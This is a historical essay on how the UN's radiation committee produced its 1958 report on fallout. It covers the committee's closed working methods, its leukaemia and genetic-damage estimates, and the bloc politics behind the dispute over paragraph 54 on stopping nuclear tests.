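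The restriction on sources, which India had twice tried to remove, affected which governments contributed. The government on Taiwan sent a report from its atomic energy council, and West Germany, South Korea and Switzerland also contributed, but nothing came from mainland China or East Germany. Hungary, which was eligible, reported on unusually radioactive rain and snow at Debrecen between April and December 1952. No central monitoring service could have supplied that kind of local record later.

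### The secretariat and the second session

Fifteen scientists with jobs at home could not work through this material in two short meetings a year. At its first session, the committee had asked the Secretary-General to add enough scientists to his staff, temporarily and in rotation, to do the technical preparation. He hired a small group between the first and second sessions and told them to put the governments' data into a form the members could use.

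Ray Appleyard, a biophysicist, ran this office as the committee's secretary. According to his later article for the IAEA, written in a personal capacity, a few scientists had stayed at headquarters since the middle of 1956, and many of them were members of national delegations who gave up their own research for a year to read documents for the UN. This overlap between the secretariat and the delegations brought in expertise that the UN did not have. It also meant that some of the people who prepared the evidence owed their place on the committee to a government, although Appleyard saw their work only as a fine example of public spirit.

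Eddy died before the second session, which ran from 26 October to 2 November 1956. Chagas of Brazil moved up to chairman, and Bacq of Belgium became vice-chairman. The members reviewed data on natural and artificial radioactivity and the methods of measuring it, genetic effects, the biological effects of small doses, and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea.

The committee then set out nine questions for closer study, at least four of which concerned fallout. The first was how much strontium-90 there was at each stage on its way to people, including in the stratosphere, in material already on the ground, in air, water, soil and grass, in the main foods that contain calcium, and in human bones and urine, with special attention to children's skeletons. The second was how much calcium and ordinary strontium soils and foods contained, because this can affect how much strontium-90 the body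 takes up. Others dealt with caesium-137, a second long-lived product of nuclear explosions, and with the short-lived substances in fallout. Such questions were useful to a divided committee because a Soviet and an American laboratory could each measure strontium in milk and compare results without first agreeing on whether nuclear tests should continue.

The members also approved a statement for medical journals on doctors' responsibility in using X-rays. The two blocs could easily agree on this subject. It was scientifically sound, since the committee noted that medical radiation was known to be the largest artificial source of radiation to the reproductive organs in some countries. It also suited the testing powers, which had argued all along that people should compare fallout with other sources of radiation.

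The first progress report contained no findings on the danger of fallout. Its main text was four pages listing sessions, officers, subjects and questions. Appleyard explained that the committee kept all its substantive conclusions for the comprehensive report because it first had to see how the parts of the subject fitted together. India had won a requirement for yearly reports in 1955, but it did not get yearly conclusions on radiation. For two years, the delay spared the scientists from having to defend unfinished conclusions before the General Assembly.

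### Closed rooms, a blackboard and chalk

The committee met again in 1957 and early in 1958 to decide the form and content of the comprehensive report and draft it. By then it had received more than 200 reports from governments, and its members compared them with the ordinary scientific literature. UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) takes up 22 pages of the published volume.

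Appleyard wrote that the members had deliberately kept their methods as informal as possible. They held few plenary meetings with official records, and used them for resolutions and documents already agreed on, for electing officers and for setting dates and places. They did all the substantive work in closed working groups without official records, and a rapporteur did not always summarise a group's discussion for the plenary.

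A group's membership could change from day to day, depending on the problem. Those with the most interest in the question and the most to contribute attended, and according to Appleyard no national delegation ever pressed for a place. He joked that countless experiments had shown that a technical working group needs a hard problem, a good chairman, a blackboard and plenty of chalk. The committee had the first two from the start, and the UN supplied the others.

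The calculations required physicists and biologists to work together. A physicist cannot calculate a dose without knowing which tissue matters. For leukaemia it is the bone marrow and for inherited damage the reproductive organs, and strontium in bone gives them very different doses. The members therefore had to start from the biology, calculate the dose to the right tissue, and then return to the biology to estimate the harm. One United Nations working paper for the comprehensive report followed this sequence for fallout. It traced radioactive debris from the stratosphere to estimate the amount of strontium-90 in bone, calculated the rate at which the marrow received radiation, and added up the dose over 70 years, roughly a lifetime. It turned to the possible biological consequences of weapons tests only after more than a hundred paragraphs.

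Appleyard claimed that the members' disagreements were more between biologists and physicists than between countries. This is plausible, because physicists could check a strontium reading by repeating it, while biologists had to guess at the effects of doses too small to test. But he had good reason to stress harmony, since he was the committee's secretary and was writing for a sister organisation shortly after the General Assembly had extended the committee's mandate. The working groups kept no official minutes against which to check his claim.

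He thought that meeting behind closed doors kept frank talk from becoming politically charged. If a Soviet delegate accepted an American estimate in a recorded meeting, or an American accepted a Soviet one, a newspaper or his own foreign ministry could quote him. In a working group, he could change his mind at the blackboard without being quoted. This privacy makes it hard to find out who gave way on what. Splitting into groups probably also favoured governments that had sent several scientists, since a single delegate could not sit in two groups at once.

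Two early decisions made agreement easier. The committee would print any minority's views in full, so members who disagreed did not have to either sign a text they thought wrong or block it. According to Appleyard, this freed members from seeking an artificial unanimity, and in the end only one paragraph needed a statement of minority views. The committee also consistently refused to set maximum permissible doses. Its members thought that experts could assess the risk, but that governments should decide how much of it to accept, because that involved social, economic and political judgements.

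### Advice and instructions from home

Each state keeps a permanent mission at the UN in New York, which works much like an embassy. Appleyard wrote that the missions were always available to advise the scientists on keeping the discussion scientific rather than political. He presented this as a help, but the diplomats were also well placed to tell the scientists what their governments would like to hear.

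The American papers show most clearly how this worked. The exchange between Warren and the Atomic Energy Commission in May 1956 looks more like co-operation than command. Dunham asked Warren what material he wanted, and Warren told him. No one in that conversation told Warren what to argue at the UN. He had little need of instructions, because he had worked in or alongside the agency for years and knew its views as well as anyone.

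By the spring of 1958, when the draft of the comprehensive report was circulating, diplomats had become more involved. Spiegel, an official in the State Department's atomic energy office, had evidently seen or heard about several versions before the committee adopted any of them. He wrote in *Memorandum for the Files by Spiegel (S/AE)* that unless the text had changed radically from earlier drafts, its release "should not cause us too many difficulties". He found the facts and conclusions similar to those that the American academy and Britain's Medical Research Council had published in June 1956. He sent a copy to the Atomic Energy Commission.

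In the State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, the American mission in New York advised Washington to fully back the committee and its scientific conclusions, and to publish worldwide fallout data promptly and regularly. The mission thought that calling the danger "negligible" had become counter-productive. It sounded more worried in *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, which the file number in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* dates to 14 May 1958. There it wrote that the comprehensive report would probably strengthen opposition to nuclear tests, even though the report showed that the hazards from the tests were only a fraction of those from medical and natural sources.

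American officials were thus judging the report's likely effect on the public before the committee had adopted it. It is less clear whether any of them told Warren what to argue. In these papers they worried about how people would use the report but did not try to rewrite its estimates of dose or disease. Spiegel's memorandum suggests this was because the science already resembled what American and British experts had published at home.

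The evidence for Britain is much thinner. Stephen Swingler, a Labour member of parliament, asked Macmillan to get the committee to hurry because radioactivity from tests was growing. Macmillan answered that he understood the work to be nearly complete. He called UNSCEAR "a joint committee of the United Nations on which we are represented", which fits the British position of 1955 that the members spoke for their governments. He did not offer to pass Swingler's request on to Pochin. Someone was clearly keeping the government informed of progress, but Hansard does not show whether ministers or officials also commented on the drafts.

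The evidence that Moscow instructed its scientists is indirect. In June 1958 the Soviet delegation proposed that the committee call for an immediate end to nuclear tests, which had been its government's position since 1955. Soviet scientists are very unlikely to have done this at the UN without approval from Moscow. They may also have believed what they were saying, since many scientists outside the Soviet Union agreed with them. Without Soviet papers on the matter, nobody can tell how detailed their instructions were, or whether they had any on the purely scientific chapters. The United States has published its cables, so the fuller American record does not show that Washington followed the committee's work more closely than Moscow did.

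### June 1958: adoption

The fifth session lasted only five days, from 9 to 13 June 1958, so the members must have settled most of the text beforehand. How closely they went through the final wording is hard to reconstruct because the committee drafted off the record. According to a report by the Atomic Energy Commission, the members unanimously approved the comprehensive report, voted down the Soviet proposal on tests, and agreed to include a Soviet and an Indian text as footnotes.

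The vote on the Soviet proposal showed that a majority could decide a disputed question, a point the delegates had left open in 1955. But the members seem to have reserved voting for electing officers and for adopting resolutions and finished documents in plenary. Working groups produced the scientific content, and on Appleyard's account their members argued until they agreed on a text. A vote on the risk of leukaemia would have made little sense, because a majority would not have made an estimate any more accurate.

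The committee sent its report to the Secretary-General on 13 June, the last day of the session and more than two weeks before the deadline. According to the United Nations, he distributed it to governments on 10 August, along with a working paper on how to calculate doses and effects from fallout. Outside experts could therefore check the method as well as the results.

Before the scientists went home, the Secretary-General told them that he would recommend keeping the committee going indefinitely, with broader terms of reference. Warren replied that a broad charter was desirable but that the committee's future work should be "deliberative rather than operational", in the words of the Atomic Energy Commission. It should keep reviewing evidence and not start running laboratories or monitoring stations. In May 1956 he had warned the American advisers to expect pressure for regional laboratories.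 His advice matched what the United States had wanted in 1955, but Appleyard, who worked for the UN, also thought that having no operational duties had made the scientific discussions a good deal easier.

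## How the 1958 report stated findings that both blocs could accept

The report the scientists adopted in June 1958 separated measurements of radiation from its effects on people. UNSCEAR's *Physical data* (1958), a nine-page chapter, covered the measurements. Later, *Somatic effects of radiation* (1958) covered leukaemia and other illnesses in exposed people, and then *Genetic effects of radiation* (1958) covered inherited damage. Only the final chapter, chapter VII, combined the physics and the biology to estimate how many people radiation might harm.

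Dealing with measurements before risks probably helped the divided committee, because a scientist could accept the other bloc's figure for strontium-90 in milk without yet conceding anything about leukaemia. When the members reached chapter VII, they could start from measurements they had already accepted and argue about how much risk these implied.

### Sixteen steps from a bomb to bone marrow

The experts' reasoning is easiest to follow in the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), the working paper issued with the report. The secretariat and a group of the committee's experts finished it just before the June session. The other members had no time to study and accept it, so its results are not findings of the committee. But the experts took most of their data and assumptions from the report's annexes and showed every stage of the calculation.

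The experts counted sixteen steps between a nuclear explosion and the dose that strontium-90 gives to bone marrow. They set out each step separately, so a member could doubt one without rejecting the rest. For example, researchers disagreed about how quickly debris leaves the stratosphere. Their estimates ranged from about 7 to 20 per cent a year, and the experts used 10 per cent.

On two questions, the experts calculated results for several possible answers instead of choosing one. The first was whether governments would go on testing, which science could not predict. The experts calculated doses for tests that stopped at the end of 1958, 1968, 1978 or 1988, and for tests that never stopped. For continued testing, they used two rates from the report's annex on fallout. At the lower rate, new tests would add just enough debris to keep fallout coming down as fast as in 1958. At the higher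 rate, tests would add as much debris each year as the average for 1954–58, more than twice the lower rate. A scientist could accept all these projections without saying whether tests ought to continue.

The other question was whether radiation causes leukaemia only above a threshold dose. The experts did the calculation both with and without a threshold, and explained that they chose these assumptions because they gave extreme results, not because either was more likely than others. A member who thought the truth lay in between could still accept the calculations.

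### The leukaemia estimate

For the case without a threshold, the experts assumed a world population of 3 billion. They also assumed that if a million people each received one rem to all of their marrow, there would be 1.5 extra cases of leukaemia a year for 15 years, or about 23 in total. For fallout, a rem is about the same as a rad.

The dose depended on what people ate. The experts calculated it for a milk diet and a rice diet, as if one food or the other supplied all the calcium in the body. For the same amount of fallout on the ground, rice put six times as much strontium-90 into new bone as milk did. At the lower rate of testing, the milk calculation goes as follows:

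1. Strontium-90 on the ground levels off at 120 millicuries (a measure of radioactivity) per square kilometre, averaged over the places where people live.
2. Each of those millicuries leads to 0.15 units of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in new bone, which gives 18 units.
3. Each unit gives the marrow 0.6 millirem a year, or 10.8 millirem in all. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem.
4. The experts halved this, to allow for the slow renewal of the skeleton and the smaller amount of marrow in children. The result is 5.4 millirem for each year of testing.
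5. Three billion people × 23 cases per million per rem × 0.0054 rem = about 370 cases.

The United Nations paper gives 365, and the difference presumably comes from rounding. Each figure in the table is the total number of leukaemia cases that would ever result from one year of testing or, in the last row, one year of natural radiation.

| Assumption | Milk diet | Rice diet |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold, lower rate of testing | 365 | 2,190 |
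| No threshold, higher rate of testing | 820 | 4,920 |
| Threshold higher than anyone's total dose | 0 | 0 |
| No threshold, natural radiation | 6,800 | 6,800 |

The higher rate also applied to 1954 through 1958, so on the no-threshold assumption, testing in those five years alone would eventually cause between 4,100 and 24,600 cases, even if the tests then stopped.

The row of zeros depends on where the threshold lies, if one exists. According to the experts, the data showed only that it could be anywhere from 0 to 400 rem. The highest average lifetime dose they calculated was 6.76 rem, for people who lived on rice if tests continued indefinitely at the higher rate. Because strontium-90 is unevenly spread in bone, some of the marrow might receive ten times the average, or about 68 rem. If the threshold is 400 rem, doses from fallout would be far below it. If it is 30 rem, some people would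 exceed it, but the experts could not say how many of them would fall ill.

They also warned that these were numbers nobody could rule out with the knowledge then available, and that none was the expected result or even a likely one. This weak claim was easy to sign because a scientist had only to admit that he could not disprove the figure of 4,920 cases, and did not have to believe it.

### Ranges for inherited damage

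The experts assumed that genetic effects had no threshold, and they gave a range of estimates because they were unsure of two quantities. They estimated that natural mutations already affected 1 to 4 per cent of births. They put the doubling dose, the dose that would double this share if everyone received it from conception to the age of 30, at 10 to 100 rem. Together, these fourfold and tenfold uncertainties made the highest estimate of genetic effects forty times the lowest.

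For a future population of 5 billion, one year of testing at the higher rate would lead to between 1,140 and 45,600 major genetic effects, and one year of natural radiation to between 21,500 and 860,000. The first range is 5.3 per cent of the second at both ends, because the uncertain biology is the same for both sources and cancels out in the ratio. So the experts knew the ratio of fallout to natural radiation far better than the number of victims.

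The leukaemia figures vary more because diet affects the dose from fallout but not the dose from natural radiation. The figure for fallout is 5 per cent of the figure for natural radiation among milk drinkers at the lower rate of testing, and 72 per cent among rice eaters at the higher rate. The higher percentage would have reassured few people in Asia, but both fit the American mission's description of the hazards as a fraction of those from other sources.

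The experts left carbon-14 out of the total. Nuclear explosions produce this radioactive form of carbon, which has a half-life of about 5,600 years. The experts estimated that the tests so far had committed humanity to 40 to 80 millirem from carbon-14, compared with 27 millirem to the reproductive organs from the other fallout. Including carbon-14 would have more than doubled the genetic dose, but its dose would be spread over thousands of years, and they did not know how to compare that with a dose people receive within a lifetime. They reported it separately and noted that it might exceed the rest.

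That same month, the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958) that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause cancer, genetic disorders or other harm in about 10,000 people. The UN experts were more cautious about the same long-lived carbon and left readers to decide how much weight to give it.

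### The draft figures of May 1958

The American mission had reported higher numbers from the committee's draft on 14 May. According to its cable to the State Department, these were yearly figures for continued tests under the most disadvantageous assumptions, and the drafters still considered them tentative. The table compares them with the working paper's results for the higher rate of testing. The two columns are roughly comparable because, if tests continue at a steady rate for long enough, the number of cases per calendar year levels off at the total that one year of testing eventually causes.

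| Effect | May draft, cases a year | Working paper, cases per year of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 2,000–30,000 | 820–4,920 without a threshold |
| Bone tumours | 6,000–170,000 | No estimate |
| Major genetic defects | 1,000–120,000 | 1,140–45,600 |

The draft's highest leukaemia figure, 30,000, is about six times the working paper's 4,920. Two assumptions could explain most of the gap. The experts had assumed that the extra risk ends 15 years after exposure, and noted that a lifelong risk would raise the count 2.3 times. They had also halved the dose in step 4. The report's annex used a simpler method, which assumes that all the calcium in the body carries as much strontium-90 as the calcium in the current diet. The experts called this an obvious overestimate. Without these two reductions, 4,920 becomes a little over 22,000, so two defensible choices could change the result more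 than fourfold. This calculation is a reconstruction, and the drafters may have reached 30,000 in some other way.

It is harder to say how much the estimates changed between May and the adopted text. The United Nations experts wrote that the annual figures in the report's annex came from more conservative calculations and were "not far" from the results of their own method. If so, either the committee had lowered its highest leukaemia estimate by June or the experts considered a sixfold difference "not far". The second is quite possible, because the field accepted a fortyfold range in estimates of genetic damage.

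### Wording that survived from the draft

The same cable listed statements that the American mission thought might alarm the public. The American scientist still signed the conclusions, and at least three of the statements were in them when the UN released the report in August, as the quotations in the N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* show. The first was that even the smallest amounts of radiation are liable to cause harmful "genetic, and perhaps also somatic, effects". The second was that the effects take so long to appear that the full extent of the damage is not immediately apparent. The third was that even a slow rise in radioactivity might harm large populations before anyone could identify the cause.

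The members were prepared to say that small doses could cause genetic damage, but they did not agree that small doses could cause leukaemia. The word "perhaps" in the first sentence let them leave that possibility open without settling the dispute about thresholds.

The scientists gave two warnings about the overall uncertainty. The first was that mankind should proceed with great caution, because the estimates might be too low. The second was that the estimates might exaggerate the danger of long exposure to low levels of radiation, and that only further research could settle the matter. A government that was testing bombs could quote the second warning, and its critics could quote the first. The text did not favour either, though "great caution" is a stronger phrase than anything in the second warning.

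The members also grouped the sources of radiation in two ways, both of them correct. The first was by who receives the dose. Natural radiation and fallout reach nearly everyone, while only some people receive radiation from medicine or work. The Western delegations preferred this grouping because it put fallout beside natural radiation, which gives people a much larger dose. The second was by what people can change. They can reduce medical and occupational exposure and stop testing weapons, but they cannot do anything about natural radiation or the fallout already in the stratosphere. The Soviet delegation preferred this grouping because it put bomb tests among the few sources that governments could stop.

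### The same tables in two speeches

The General Assembly's First Committee took up the report on 5 December 1958. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), James Barco, for the United States, said that the doses tabulated in chapter VII corresponded very closely to the figures that the US National Academy of Sciences had published in June 1956. He repeated the report's caution that any estimate of effects could only be tentative, with wide margins of uncertainty. He also said that the United States had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries, analysed some 25,000 samples and supplied about a fifth of the reports and papers used as evidence. The record of his speech gives no estimate of how many people might fall ill.

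Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, said the findings indicated that continued testing at the present rate could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a single generation. He did not mention margins of uncertainty or the larger doses from natural and medical sources. He stressed how unevenly fallout was distributed, saying that people in Asian countries, and others who lived mainly on cereals such as rice and wheat, absorbed far more strontium than Europeans and North Americans, who got theirs mostly through milk. He also accused the United States of testing in the Pacific in the spring and summer, when the winds tended to blow towards Asia.

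The record gives Zorin's total of 3,750,000 cases without the calculation, but it falls well within the range in the May draft. If a generation is 30 years, his total comes to 125,000 cases a year. In the draft, the lowest figures for the three kinds of harm he named add up to 9,000 cases a year and the highest to 320,000, or 270,000 to 9.6 million over 30 years. Zorin's total is about two fifths of the maximum.

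Zorin's total of 125,000 could still have been the highest figure in the final report if the committee had lowered its estimates after May. The working paper's highest counts for leukaemia and genetic damage add up to about 50,500 a year. To reach 125,000, Zorin would have needed to add 74,500 bone tumours, less than half the draft's upper figure for them. He may therefore have used a value from the middle of that range or the highest value from a narrower one, but the total alone is not enough to tell which.

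His phrase "within a single generation" is more doubtful. Strontium-90 would build up on the ground for decades before the yearly number of cases reached its full level. In the working paper's projections, if tests continued at the higher rate until 1988 and then stopped, the most exposed people would receive only 44 per cent of the lifetime marrow dose that endless testing would produce. Only a later generation would therefore see thirty years of cases at the full rate, and only if the tests never stopped. Delegates who heard the figure in 1958 probably thought it referred to themselves and their children.

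In May the American mission had told the State Department that other countries might use the report's figures without the qualifications. Zorin did so, and Barco was just as selective, giving the qualifications without the figures. South Africa's delegate did much the same as Barco, saying that the finding of wide uncertainty had particularly impressed him and that a great part of the existing hazards came from medical, industrial and other civil uses.

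### How much the members had agreed on

The 1958 report allowed for anything from no leukaemia cases to several thousand a year from fallout, so agreement on this point was worth little. The members had not settled whether fallout causes the disease, and their figures could not answer the question because they did not know where a threshold might lie.

The complaint is weaker for genetic damage. The range is very wide, but even the May draft's lowest figure was 1,000 serious defects a year, and the adopted text linked genetic harm to the smallest doses. This is hard to reconcile with the American and British position in 1955 that properly safeguarded tests posed no threat to human health. The upper figures also meant that someone who predicted millions of victims a year could not cite the committee in support.

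Arthur Lall of India valued the estimates more highly. He told the UN General Assembly that those in chapter VII were the first of their kind in any international document and, though approximate, among the most important parts of the report. He specified "international" because national estimates already existed. In *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (September 1957), the Federation of American Scientists had already tried to reconcile experts who seemed to contradict one another.

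Lall's point does not really answer the complaint, because a first estimate can still be imprecise, but it does identify what was new. In December, Barco and Zorin both argued from a report that scientists from their own countries had signed. They picked different numbers from it, but neither said the committee's numbers were wrong.

Lall did criticise the measurements, saying that a few countries had supplied most of the data, which were "grossly inadequate" for calculating world averages. Strontium-90 had come down mostly between 10 and 50 degrees north, where much of the world's population lives, and countries disagreed considerably about how much had fallen there. He also regretted that the committee had received no information from a large part of the world, by which he must have meant chiefly mainland China. Agreement should have been easiest on the report's physical chapters, but even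 there, part of what the members agreed on was averages of conflicting readings.

Rolf Sievert, who spoke for Sweden and had sat on the committee, said its members were unanimous on the science and had divided mainly over their terms of reference, when they discussed the paragraph on ending contamination from tests. He then told the delegates that some of the science was already in doubt. The committee had warned less than six months earlier that its estimates might be too high or too low, and Sievert had new evidence for both possibilities. Recent experiments suggested that very small doses, spread over long periods, might not cause mutations in proportion to the dose. If leukaemia also began with mutations, the long-term danger from strontium-90 might be negligible. But scientists had also found fallout particles radioactive enough to kill any cells they touched within hours, and Swedish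 instruments had just recorded five times more radioactivity in the upper atmosphere than ever before.

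## June 1958: the dispute over paragraph 54 on stopping nuclear tests

After estimating the harm fallout might do, the members had to decide what to say about the tests that produced it. Their governments openly disagreed about testing. The Soviet Union demanded an end to tests, India had been asking for a standstill since 1954, and the United States and Britain were still exploding bombs in the Pacific. Paragraph 54 of chapter VII covered the question. The members had drafts of it from the Soviet, Indian and Belgian delegations and adopted the Belgian one.

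Other governments were waiting for the scientists' report. The United Nations record of a First Committee debate in November 1957 shows one delegate saying that the report would no doubt serve as a basis for UN measures. On 14 November the General Assembly asked the scientists to finish as early as possible, and it put their report on its agenda for autumn 1958, as the United Nations later noted.

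The Soviet Union had announced on 31 March 1958 that it was suspending its nuclear tests, and it did not resume them until the autumn. If the committee had called in June for all tests to stop at once, only the United States and Britain would have had tests to stop.

In the committee's terms of reference, the General Assembly neither asked it to call for an end to nuclear tests nor forbade it to do so. The Assembly had left out a 1955 Soviet amendment, recorded in a United Nations list of disarmament proposals, that would have urged the nuclear powers to keep working towards an agreement on ending tests. A Western scientist could take this to mean that the Assembly wanted the committee to avoid the subject, and a Soviet scientist could answer that nobody had forbidden him to draw the obvious conclusion from the evidence.

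### The Belgian draft and the American telegram

The Belgian draft existed at least a month before the committee's last session. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, discussed it in a secret telegram to the State Department on 14 May. He understood that officials in Washington thought the draft was the "best obtainable under circumstances in committee".

The phrase suggests that they would have preferred something weaker but had decided that the other members would not accept it. It is also the clearest sign in the American papers that Washington had a view on the wording of a particular paragraph. Lodge did not mention instructing Shields Warren, the American representative, but Warren almost certainly knew what the department thought.

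Lodge was less comfortable with the draft. He quoted its central claim, that ending contamination from nuclear explosions was one of the steps that would benefit human health. He expected people inside and outside the UN to read this as a call to suspend tests.

Lodge then went through the replies his government could make. It could say that it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment, and that the committee had recognised that other things mattered besides health. Lodge thought the pressure to suspend tests would grow anyway. The government could also argue that defending the West justified some danger from radiation. He doubted that this would persuade many people, because they regarded the United States as ahead in atomic weapons and because most of the military benefits were secret. Finally, the government could stress how uncertain the scientists' conclusions were,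 but critics would answer that any error should be on the safe side.

Lodge also noted that the National Academy of Sciences had included qualifications about Western security in its 1956 report, which a UN committee with Soviet members would never do. The UN's name would also bring the findings much more attention.

He advised that if the government was moving towards a suspension of tests, it should announce this before the UN released the report. Otherwise, it should have a constructive answer ready that took the medical problems fully into account. He did not suggest trying to change the paragraph.

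### The three drafts

The table gives the main statement in each draft. The first two descriptions are based on the N.Z. Press Association's report, which quoted a phrase from the Soviet draft and paraphrased the Indian one.

| Draft | Main statement | Kind of statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet | There should be "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons" | Call for a policy | Lost by 3 to 10, with 2 abstentions |
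| Indian | Nuclear tests are at present the main source of the rise in world-wide contamination | Statement of fact | Lost with 5 for, 5 against and 5 abstentions |
| Belgian | Ending contamination by nuclear explosions is one of the steps that would benefit health | Judgement about health | Became paragraph 54 |

The Soviet and Belgian drafts covered similar subjects, but the Soviet draft would have told governments to stop testing and when to do so, while the Belgian draft described how stopping would affect people's health. Recommending an end to tests on health grounds also requires assuming that no benefit of testing outweighs the harm. An American scientist who thought tests were necessary for his country's defence could therefore sign the Belgian text without contradicting himself. A Soviet scientist could sign it because he agreed with it, even though he also believed that tests should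 stop.

The drafts also differed on what should stop. The Soviet delegation wanted an end to test explosions, whereas the Belgians wrote of ending contamination. A government that learned to test without releasing fallout could meet the Belgian condition and keep testing, which is why Lodge mentioned cleaner bombs. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made a similar distinction in a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but permitted them underground.

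According to the press agency's paraphrase, the Indian draft would have identified the cause of the rising contamination and left readers to draw their own conclusions, without calling for an end to nuclear tests or stating the benefits of ending them.

### The votes

The committee printed the two rejected drafts as footnotes and recorded how each country had voted on them. The N.Z. Press Association copied out both lists of votes.

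| Countries | Soviet draft | Indian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, United Arab Republic | For | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Belgium | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States, France, Brazil, Japan | Against | For |
| Britain, Australia, Argentina, Mexico, Sweden | Against | Against |
| Canada | Against | Abstained |

The vote on the Soviet draft mostly followed the blocs. Both Soviet-bloc members voted for it, and all of the six Western allies except Belgium voted against it. Of the seven other members, five voted against, India abstained and the United Arab Republic, which had taken over Egypt's seat, voted in favour. Even without the five votes against from this last group, the draft would have failed by 3 to 5.

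The United Arab Republic had its own reason for wanting tests to stop. On 13 June, the day the committee sent off its report, the country's representative, A. Halawani, told the committee that French tests in the Sahara would gravely endanger African countries because sandstorms would spread the radioactive material. Valerian Zorin later cited this statement from the committee's official record, according to the UN General Assembly. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

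The vote on the Indian draft is harder to explain. The United States and France voted for a statement that blamed nuclear tests for the rise in contamination, while the Soviet Union and its two supporters abstained. The vote was tied 5 to 5, and a tied proposal fails under the General Assembly's usual rules for its committees. The draft would have passed if the Soviet Union or either of its supporters had voted for it.

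Both lists add up to fifteen names, so a simple copying error is unlikely. One possible explanation is that the Indian text was meant to replace the Belgian one. In that case the Americans could have accepted a bare statement of fact and avoided the clause about the benefits of ending contamination, which worried Lodge. The Soviet delegation would have seen little reason to help them. This is a guess, and it depends on the Indian draft containing nothing beyond what the press agency reported.

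Disagreement about the facts cannot easily explain the result. In chapter III, the members had written that contamination comes from nuclear explosions and might also come from radioactive waste and accidents, but that doses from waste and accidents were negligible at the time. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) reprints this passage. It implies that tests were the main source, as the Indian draft apparently stated. The five countries that voted against the draft did not object to the passage, so they must have objected either to repeating the point in the conclusions or to something else in India's text.

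Belgium wanted everyone to accept its own text, which may explain why it abstained on both drafts.

### What the committee adopted

Paragraph 54 begins by describing contamination from nuclear explosions as a growing addition to radiation levels around the world. The members wrote that it involved "new and largely unknown hazards to present and future populations", which the people exposed could not control.

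The members then concluded that all steps designed to minimise people's exposure to radiation would benefit human health. They could say this without settling whether small doses cause leukaemia, because they already agreed about the genetic harm.

The scientists gave two examples of such steps, avoiding unnecessary exposure from medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons". This put X-rays and bombs in the same sentence, as the Western delegations had wanted since 1955. But the scientists spoke of avoiding only *unnecessary* medical exposure, which implies that some of it is worth having, and they made no such allowance for fallout.

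In the last sentence, the committee acknowledged that effective control of all these sources involved national and international decisions "which lie outside the scope of its work". An American official could cite this sentence to show that the committee had not called for an end to tests. The sentence was also true, since the scientists had not studied whether tests made any country safer or whether anyone could detect violations of a ban.

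The testing powers conceded more in paragraph 54 than one would guess from the vote on the Soviet draft. Their own scientists had now agreed that people would be healthier if contamination from the tests stopped. The United States had enough support to defeat the Soviet draft easily, but the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and perhaps India might have refused to sign a text that didn't mention ending contamination. This risk is probably what the State Department meant by the circumstances in the committee.

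The two sides did not need to bargain much further, because the committee had already decided to print minority views. The Soviet delegation could vote for the whole report and still have its own draft printed in a footnote, along with the names of the ten countries that had opposed it. The committee treated India's minority view the same way. The members then adopted the report unanimously.

### How people read the paragraph

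Paragraph 54 did not interrupt the American tests. Within a week of the committee's last meeting, Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission reported that the president had approved more explosions in the series already under way in the Pacific.

The public reaction was closer to what Lodge had expected. When the UN released the report in August, the N.Z. Press Association began its story by reporting that stopping nuclear explosions would benefit human health, and the Christchurch newspaper that printed the story said the same in its headline. Both left out the distinction between ending explosions and ending contamination. The agency quoted the final sentence, on decisions outside the committee's work, only after several sentences on the dangers of fallout.

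President Eisenhower announced on 22 August that the United States was ready to negotiate an end to nuclear tests, and that it would suspend its own tests for a year from the start of the talks if the Soviet Union did not resume testing. Lodge had wanted any such announcement to come before the report, but it came twelve days afterwards. The more immediate prompt was a conference in Geneva, where experts from both blocs had agreed the day before that a system for detecting violations was technically feasible. The scientific committee's report may have added to the pressure on Eisenhower, but the order of events does not show that it changed his mind.

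That autumn, delegates in the First Committee used the conclusion much as Lodge had predicted. According to the United Nations record of the later plenary debate, they cited it as one reason to deal with tests urgently. India and thirteen other states proposed a resolution calling for an immediate end to tests. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations (1958) reported to Washington on 1 November that the delegates had deleted this call by 36 votes to 26, with 19 abstentions, and that India had then withdrawn the resolution.

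So about a third of all UN members were willing to support a demand that only a fifth of the scientific committee had supported in June. This is partly because the Western allies had a larger share of the seats on the committee. India's behaviour suggests another reason. Its scientist abstained on a call for immediate cessation in June, but its diplomats sponsored one in October. The Indian government evidently did not object to the demand itself, but its delegation apparently thought a scientific committee was the wrong place to make it.

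Opponents of testing could make their case without paragraph 54. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, an advisory body of legal experts from governments including India, Japan and the United Arab Republic, concluded in 1964 that a nuclear test was an international wrong because scientific data showed that it caused harm. The committee's appendix of extracts from the 1958 report stops at paragraph 52 of chapter VII. The lawyers presumably found the scientific paragraphs enough for their argument.

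### Sievert's explanation and Zorin's

Rolf Sievert gave Sweden's account of the dispute in the First Committee on 5 December. He said that members disagreed over paragraph 54 mainly about how to interpret UNSCEAR's terms of reference, and that they were still unanimous on the scientific parts of the report. On this view, a scientist could vote against the Soviet draft solely because the Assembly had not asked UNSCEAR for advice on weapons.

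Zorin treated the two texts as different versions of one conclusion. He told the UN General Assembly that the scientists had found it imperative to halt contamination from nuclear tests, and that the Soviet draft "had made that point more forthrightly" than the paragraph the majority adopted. Both drafts pointed in the same direction, but Zorin attributed the stronger Soviet conclusion to the adopted paragraph, which said only that halting contamination would be good for health and that governments had other things to decide.

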